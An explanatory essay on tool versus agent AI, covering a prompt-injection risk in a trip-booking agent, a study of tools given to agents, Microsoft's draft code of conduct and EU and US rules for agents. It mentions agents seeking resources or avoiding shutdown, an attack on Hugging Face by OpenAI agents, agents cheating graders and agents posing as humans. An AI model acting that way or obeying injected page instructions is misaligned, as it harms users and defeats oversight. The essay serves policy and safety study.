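If a human causes a fraction $h$ of a system's delay, automating the rest can never make the system more than $1/h$ times as fast. In Gwern's example, a trading program whose human overseer causes half of the delay can never become more than twice as fast, which would be ruinous where firms compete on fractions of a second. Human involvement can also make the results worse. In chess matches between teams of people and computers, the people at first improved the computers' play, but by around 2007 their mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

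The intelligence argument is that choosing actions helps a system learn. A medical trial that adjusts as results come in can often answer its question with fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. In the same way, an AI system can learn more from less if it chooses which data to study, how long to think and when to look something up. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can choose to only report its answer and so can do whatever a tool can.

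The proof is about what a system can achieve and doesn't address safety. The learning advantages also come mostly from choices made inside the computer. A model that decides which article to read next is acting, in Gwern's sense, but it doesn't need access to a bank account to do this. A developer could accept nearly all of the argument about intelligence and still restrict what the finished system can do to the outside world.

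The economic argument is strongest against requiring approval of every step. If a person takes five minutes to approve ten minutes of an agent's work, a faster agent can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of three. But taking a day to choose between plans for a two-year construction project adds almost no delay. This fits Drexler's claim that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, at least where the decisions are few and the work between them is long, which is not the case in fast trading or cyber defence.

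Another objection is that tools may become agents without anyone planning it. *Tools want to become agents* describes a planning tool that must find the most effective plan using its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, and may be the most effective, so the best plan could be to let the AI act. The owner can refuse, but only if they notice that the plan involves this.

A collection of narrow services can also work as one general agent. Suppose a company owns four services, which plan projects, write emails, find flaws in software and make payments. A short program sends each step of the plan to one of the other three services and returns the result to the planner, which then revises the plan. The same loop turns a language model into an agent. The planner can now use all the skills in the collection to pursue whatever goal it was given, and acquiring resources and avoiding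 shutdown would help it do so, just as they would help a single agent. Drexler argues that systems with many parts differ in structure from single agents, but also lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study. In an open agency, people break the loop by choosing the plan, but this fails if they approve whatever the planner recommends.

The AI systems that companies have built support parts of both positions. Gwern was right about demand. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a 2025 book on AI risk, attributes the spread of agents to user demand, which makes building them good business. The largest AI systems now divide work much as Drexler imagined, among hundreds of specialized copies of a model. But a model assigns the tasks, whereas Drexler wanted people to choose between plans.

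On the other hand, today's models got most of their breadth from predicting a fixed collection of text, which is closer to a tool's training than to an agent's. Many businesses also accept slower agents despite competitive pressure for more autonomy. A survey cited in *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found that 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened.

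*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the concern that if governments restrict agents while tools spread freely, the tools will keep getting better at planning, and whoever eventually builds an agent can use all of that ability at once. The essay therefore considers speeding up work on agents. Agents have since arrived, so most of the reason for hurrying is gone. The concern still applies to a tightly restricted agent, since its model may improve for years before someone removes the restrictions.

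### Booking a trip

A company using a general agent can still limit what the agent can reach. Such limits don't require agreement among rival companies, and they work whatever the agent's goal is, provided software outside the model enforces them. Instructions to the model are much weaker, because the model can misinterpret or fail to follow them.

Consider an agent that books business trips. Drexler uses travel planning as an everyday example of the open agency pattern, where the bounded task is making the reservation. In the narrow version, the agent can call only a booking tool, which accepts a flight number and an employee's name. The company's travel system lists 40 suitable flights, refuses fares above $600 and allows one booking per trip. A tester can try all 40 flights. The worst result for a single trip is a wrong flight and $600 wasted, or less if the fare is refundable.

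Suppose the same agent now has a web browser and a payment card with a $5,000 limit. If every page offers 50 things to click, there are $50^{10}$, or about $10^{17}$, possible sequences of ten clicks, not counting any text the agent might type.

| | Booking tool | Browser and payment card |
|---|---|---|
| Possible purchases | One of 40 flights | Anything on sale online |
| Largest loss on one trip | $600 | $5,000, plus anything the agent agrees to pay later |
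| Where passport details can go | The travel system | Any website |
| What an approver reads | Flight, employee and price | Clicks and typed text on an unfamiliar page |
| What the agent can't arrange | A ferry, a small guesthouse, a train during an airline strike | Very little |

The browser also exposes the agent to prompt injection from web pages, which the narrow agent doesn't open. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a page could tell the agent to enter the traveller's passport number in a form.

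The company can recover some of the lost protection. For each trip, it could issue a single-use card that works only with travel companies and has a $600 limit. It also needs a daily limit, because an agent that books 100 trips a day could otherwise waste up to $60,000. It could require fares with free cancellation for 24 hours and have someone check the bookings each afternoon. These measures limit financial losses, but they can't undo the disclosure of a passport number to a criminal.

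Restricting the browser to three airlines' websites would help with that. However, a person logged in to an airline's website can also cancel a colleague's trip, spend loyalty points or change the account's email address, so permission to use the website includes permission to do all of these. The company could block these actions one at a time, but blocking them all would amount to rebuilding the booking tool. The last row of the table shows why it may not want to do this, since travellers most need help on the day the airline goes on strike.

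### What agents can reach

In a March 2026 study, Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measured what kinds of tools people are giving to agents. The study covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish these tools in packages called servers. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created from November 2024 to February 2026.

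A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the tools by effect and by generality. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Narrow-purpose tools, like the booking tool, work in a constrained environment, while general-purpose tools, like the browser, give access to an unconstrained one. People who checked samples agreed with the model on 81% of the effect labels and 72% of the generality labels. Stein estimated use from monthly downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers.

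| Measure | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools from registered companies, share of downloads | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
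| New servers written with detectable AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Only 14% of the published tools are general-purpose, but they account for 45% of downloads over the whole period. Agents tend to act through general-purpose tools and gather information through narrow ones, since 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved action tools, while 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow.

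These figures are counts of installations, with no record of how agents then used the tools. Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, which exaggerates the use of some tools. The data leave out companies' private tools and lean toward software developers, whose tools made up 90% of server downloads. They may therefore reflect what developers are trying out more than what businesses rely on. The rise in action tools is too large for these problems to explain easily. The nine-point rise in general-purpose tools is less certain because people often disagreed with the model's labels.

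The trend matters because most permission systems work tool by tool. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and risk, so an overseer can allow it, forbid it or cap the amount. The same permission lets a browser download a file the agent needs or a piece of malware. Reviewers then have to judge each use, and they tire after a few dozen requests. Stein suggests permissions that depend on context, and proof that a person has approved consequential actions such as large transfers. Context-dependent permissions need software that can predict what a click will do, which is much harder than checking a tool's name.

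An administrator can review a list of approved tools, but an agent that can write and run code can make tools that aren't on the list. Stein warns that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents start building their own whenever they need them. Permissions for such an agent have to apply to the accounts, files and networks that its code can reach.

### Microsoft's draft code

An agent must still use acceptably whatever access it has after these restrictions. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes a goal of very advanced systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and do not have high degrees of autonomy. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that puts human control ahead of finishing a task.

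Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires that a model never resist correction or shutdown and that it communicate in ways people can understand (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*). The model must also treat any breach of the code as a failure, so it should fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft bars models from evading human oversight, carrying out offensive cyber operations or helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the July attack on Hugging Face by roughly 700 OpenAI agents "a warning shot".

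The rule about failure addresses the cause of many recent incidents, in which agents treated an obstacle as something to get past. Training agents to follow it may take more than scoring a breach as a failure. Suppose a model can honestly complete 20% of its hardest tasks, cheating always appears to work, and graders catch half of the cheating. If a success scores 1 and both honest failure and detected cheating score 0, cheating averages 0.5 and honesty 0.2. Training would favour cheating unless graders caught more than 80% of it. If they caught only half, detected cheating would have to score below −0.6 for honesty to score better. On an impossible task, honesty always scores 0, so if detected cheating also scores 0, any chance of going undetected makes cheating the better choice.

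Microsoft could also teach the rule through explanations and examples, which worked better for Anthropic than rewarding good conduct in test-like cases. Either way, the agent would have to follow the rule in situations its training didn't cover. A spending limit on a card doesn't depend on the agent's training, but it can't stop the agent from misleading its user.

The draft was open for public comment for six weeks. According to Woollacott, Microsoft has not yet used it in training and intends to publish a revised version in late 2026, which will guide the models it develops from 2027.

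## What laws and company policies require

Microsoft's draft code is a set of promises that the company can revise whenever it likes. Laws are harder to change and also bind competitors, but product safety law sets duties according to a product's purpose, and a general agent has no single purpose.

### What triggers a rule

EU lawmakers modelled much of the AI Act on product safety law, so many of its duties depend on a system's intended use. Duties can also depend on the model inside an agent, on how far the agent acts without a person, or on the size of its developer:

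| Trigger | Example | Effect on a general agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | Duties depend on the task, so one agent can move in and out of the rules within a day |
| Model | The AI Act's duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Duties apply whatever the agent does, but giving it new tools doesn't add any |
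| Autonomy | EU data protection law's limits on important decisions that machines make alone | The limits cover an agent that decides alone, but may not apply if a person approves each decision |
| Developer size | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The laws cover the largest companies' models but usually not a small company's agent |

Legal rules that depend on an agent's autonomy are easy to satisfy on paper. European regulators say human involvement must be meaningful, but reviewers who approve 97% of an agent's requests are still formally making the decisions.

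### General-purpose models in the AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the complete system separately. The model's developer is responsible for the model, and the company that built the agent is responsible for the system.

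Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It doesn't specify how wide the range must be, so the European Commission's guidelines use computing power as a rough indicator. According to *General-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (Sayssa, 2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can do many kinds of task. A model above that figure would not qualify if it could only transcribe speech.

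A higher threshold applies to the most powerful models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the legal text, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its developer shows otherwise. A common estimate of training compute for language models is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

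Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just below the threshold. Another two trillion tokens would put the model above it. The Commission can change the threshold as training methods improve and can also designate individual models.

Developers of models above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that can spread through the many products built on one model. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the code requires developers to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable,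 the developer must restrict the model's release or withhold it. At the time of the paper, 24 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

These duties suit a general agent fairly well because they don't depend on anyone naming its purpose. They account poorly for access to tools, because training compute stays the same when a customer connects the model to a browser and a payment card, even though the agent can then do much more damage. The code partly addresses this by having developers test models with tools, but a developer can't test every combination its customers will build.

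### One agent, many uses

The Act's strictest rules for complete systems apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing creditworthiness. A developer must manage the risks, keep records, make the system accurate and robust, and allow for human oversight. For most uses, the Act requires much less, such as telling people they are dealing with AI.

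Suppose a company uses an agent to write newsletters and book meeting rooms, and then a manager asks it to rank 40 job applicants. The agent is now doing high-risk work, although nobody has changed the software. The company may also have become the system's legal "provider", with the duties of a manufacturer, because the Act assigns that role to whoever changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original developer must then help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk purposes.

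Draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 would put more of the burden on the original developer. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its developer consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that advertises an agent as able to do everything would therefore struggle to argue that it did not intend the agent to be used for hiring.

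That seems fairer than leaving the manager's employer with duties it can't perform. But the developer then has to either meet the high-risk requirements across very different fields or actually limit what its product can do. The EU has moved in the opposite direction for AI in machinery and other regulated products. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a system counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for convenience or automation don't count.

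Classification is hard even for systems with one job. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Agents add borderline cases. An agent that reviews leases is probably not high-risk, but it might be if it evaluates the same leases as evidence for a court.

### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

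This works well for a program that recommends whether to grant a loan, because a bank employee can ignore the recommendation before anything happens. It is much harder for an agent in the middle of a long task. If someone stops the payroll transfer halfway, some employees may be on the old system and others on the new one, and some may not be paid correctly. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an automatic emergency stop requires someone to specify the dangerous events beforehand, and that reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to.

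The Act also places few clear duties on the organization using the agent. Developers must build in oversight measures or tell users which measures to adopt, and users must assign competent people and monitor the system. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act doesn't clearly require users to put complex oversight measures into practice. This gap is serious because the user grants the agent access to email, files and money.

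Other requirements are also hard to apply to agents. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but some tasks have no single correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. Nannini and colleagues are more concerned about agents whose behaviour changes as they accumulate memory and experience. A large enough change can legally count as a new version of the system, which needs a fresh assessment. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if nobody can trace its changes.

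No single company both understands an agent and controls it. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators usually assume a regulated firm can foresee and control the risks of its activities. But the developer does not know how each bank will use its model, and the bank may never learn of the weaknesses the developer knows about. The makers of the agent's tools often fall outside the Act's main categories.

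Both groups propose ways around this. Nannini and colleagues advise developers to start by listing an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg propose moving oversight toward the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and tools. Both proposals focus on what the agent can access and affect, which matters more here than its official category.

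### Dates now in force

Most of these high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the following dates:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
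| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of the duties already in force |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, including Article 14 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The rules for hiring, credit and similar uses were originally due to apply in August 2026, so the delay is 16 months. If software time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months during that delay, agents would complete software tasks about 20 times as long by the time Article 14 applied.

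One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that set out how developers can comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

Enforcement also depends on hiring people who can evaluate the newest agents, and they can earn far more elsewhere. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, reportedly had 125 employees in late 2025, with work ranging from policy to research support. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that the office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, whereas METR offers research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000.

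### California, New York and Illinois

American states' main rules apply to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model "designed for generality of output" using more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. The fullest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Those companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts as such an incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

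New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law for large frontier developers, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) says SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, beginning in 2028.

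The audits are important because a company can publish an impressive framework and apply it badly. Auditors will learn more if they can judge the framework itself as well as whether the company followed it.

Rules based on the developer apply regardless of what an agent is for, so no one has to decide whether ranking job applicants changes its legal status. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that rules limited to large developers may miss dangerous agents from smaller organizations. A startup with 20 employees can license a leading model and give it access to hospital computers without being subject to the main duties of any of the three laws, although they cover the company that trained the model. The laws also focus on catastrophes, so they do little about an agent that deletes one customer's records.

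### Company thresholds

The largest developers had safety frameworks before any state required them. A typical framework lists a few dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and specifies the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

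Like the EU's model rules, these frameworks don't depend on an agent having an intended use. Their weakness is that they cover only a few dangers and assess each one separately. An agent just below two thresholds could be more dangerous than one just above a single threshold if it can combine the two skills.

Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its framework's threshold for dramatically accelerated AI research. An expected speed-up is enough to meet that threshold. The company's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, but Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Critics cited that decision in an open statement covered by The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

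Meeting the threshold therefore doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training. The company still has to assess the risks and explain its reasoning in published risk reports, such as the one METR reviewed, and it can choose to delay a model. The usual argument against one company pausing alone is that less careful competitors would take the lead. This has some force, but it is also a good argument for a law that binds all the companies.

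California's SB 53 makes AI companies' safety promises only partly binding. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expects to miss a commitment can therefore remove it first, as long as the framework still meets the law's basic requirements.

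### What developers disclose

Companies that build agents publish much less than the companies that train the leading models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents. For 25 of them, the developers had disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no public information about outside testing. Only four agents had their own system card, a document that describes a system's abilities and risks.

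The index describes products from 2025, and developers may test their agents but keep the results private. Many of the agents run on models whose own developers publish long safety reports, but those reports provide little information about an agent with different tools and permissions. A hospital choosing between two agents built on the same model would often have no public evidence about the safety of the tools and permissions that distinguish them.

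### Rules designed for agents

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows a website or another agent that it is dealing with an AI agent, and can also show which agent it is and who is responsible for it. Suppose a supplier receives 300 orders in one minute. With identifiers, the supplier could see that all the orders come from copies of one agent and hold them until a person confirms them.

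Logs are especially useful for general agents because one job can involve many organizations. The bank, the email provider and the new payroll company each see only part of what the agent does in the payroll transfer. If all three record the same identifier, an investigator can put the steps in order.

Identifiers don't help against an agent that hides its identity unless services refuse to deal with unidentified agents. Staufer and colleagues found that some agents present themselves to websites as ordinary human visitors. The EU's code of practice mentions identification methods as a possible safeguard but doesn't require them. Detailed logs also need protection because they contain private information about everyone the agent deals with.

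Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that every agent have an identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task needs. Software outside the model would enforce these limits and keep records that others can verify. High-consequence systems would also have an externally controlled "safety brake" that can pause, isolate or shut them down.

Requiring a defined purpose is a sensible answer to the central problem of product safety law. The model can stay general while each agent built on it has one stated job, so testers and supervisors have something definite to check. The requirement achieves little if a company chooses a purpose as broad as "office work", but a narrow purpose makes an agent less useful, as with the agent that could book flights but not a ferry during a strike.

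Other proposals would replace fixed categories with measurements of the agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would tie cross-sector rules to an agent's generality and closer monitoring to its autonomy. Zeynep Engin and David Hand's *Toward Adaptive Categories* (2025) proposes tracking how decision authority, autonomy and accountability shift between people and AI systems. Overseers would step in as a system approached a threshold, without waiting for someone to reclassify it.

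This approach covers the case that the AI Act handles worst, in which an agent gains new abilities while its model, developer and stated purpose stay the same. If a company gives an agent a payment card, for example, the agent's efficacy rises and stricter rules apply. However, regulators need measurements that a court will accept, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores are rough. An agent's score could also change every time a user adds a tool. A practical version might attach duties to a few easily observed changes, such as gaining permission to make payments or run code on live systems.

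### Government testing

Microsoft also wants governments to test the most advanced models before release. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let officials halt the release of a model they consider too dangerous. Smith considers voluntary disclosure requirements insufficient, according to *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (AsiaOne, 2026).

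Smith would also bar private companies from AI applications designed to break encryption and from unlimited self-improvement without meaningful human oversight. Microsoft would require government tests only at the "true frontier" and leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Constantin reports that these limits are meant to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. But the limits would also exempt models that nobody can recall once they are public.

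Mandatory testing would give outsiders access that a company can now refuse. But it would have the same limits as other tests of a general agent, so it would probably be most useful for a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, where governments have expertise and secret information that companies lack.

### The case against heavier rules

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already overregulates high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus mostly postponed the problem instead of fixing it. According to the Omnibus itself, late standards and missing national authorities made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

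Others suspect large companies of wanting rules that hurt their competitors. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, writes that Microsoft's proposals look like an attempt to hold back smaller rivals. The exemption for open-weight models weakens that criticism, and a proposal can be good even if its author benefits. But fixed compliance costs favour large companies. A $2 million annual compliance bill would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $10 million.

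The objection about burden applies most to rules that require a developer to foresee every use of a general agent, because no developer can do that, however much it spends. It applies less to requirements for identifiers, logs and incident reports, which don't depend on foresight and cost much less. Those measures mostly help after something has gone wrong, so they can't replace limits on what an agent is allowed to access.
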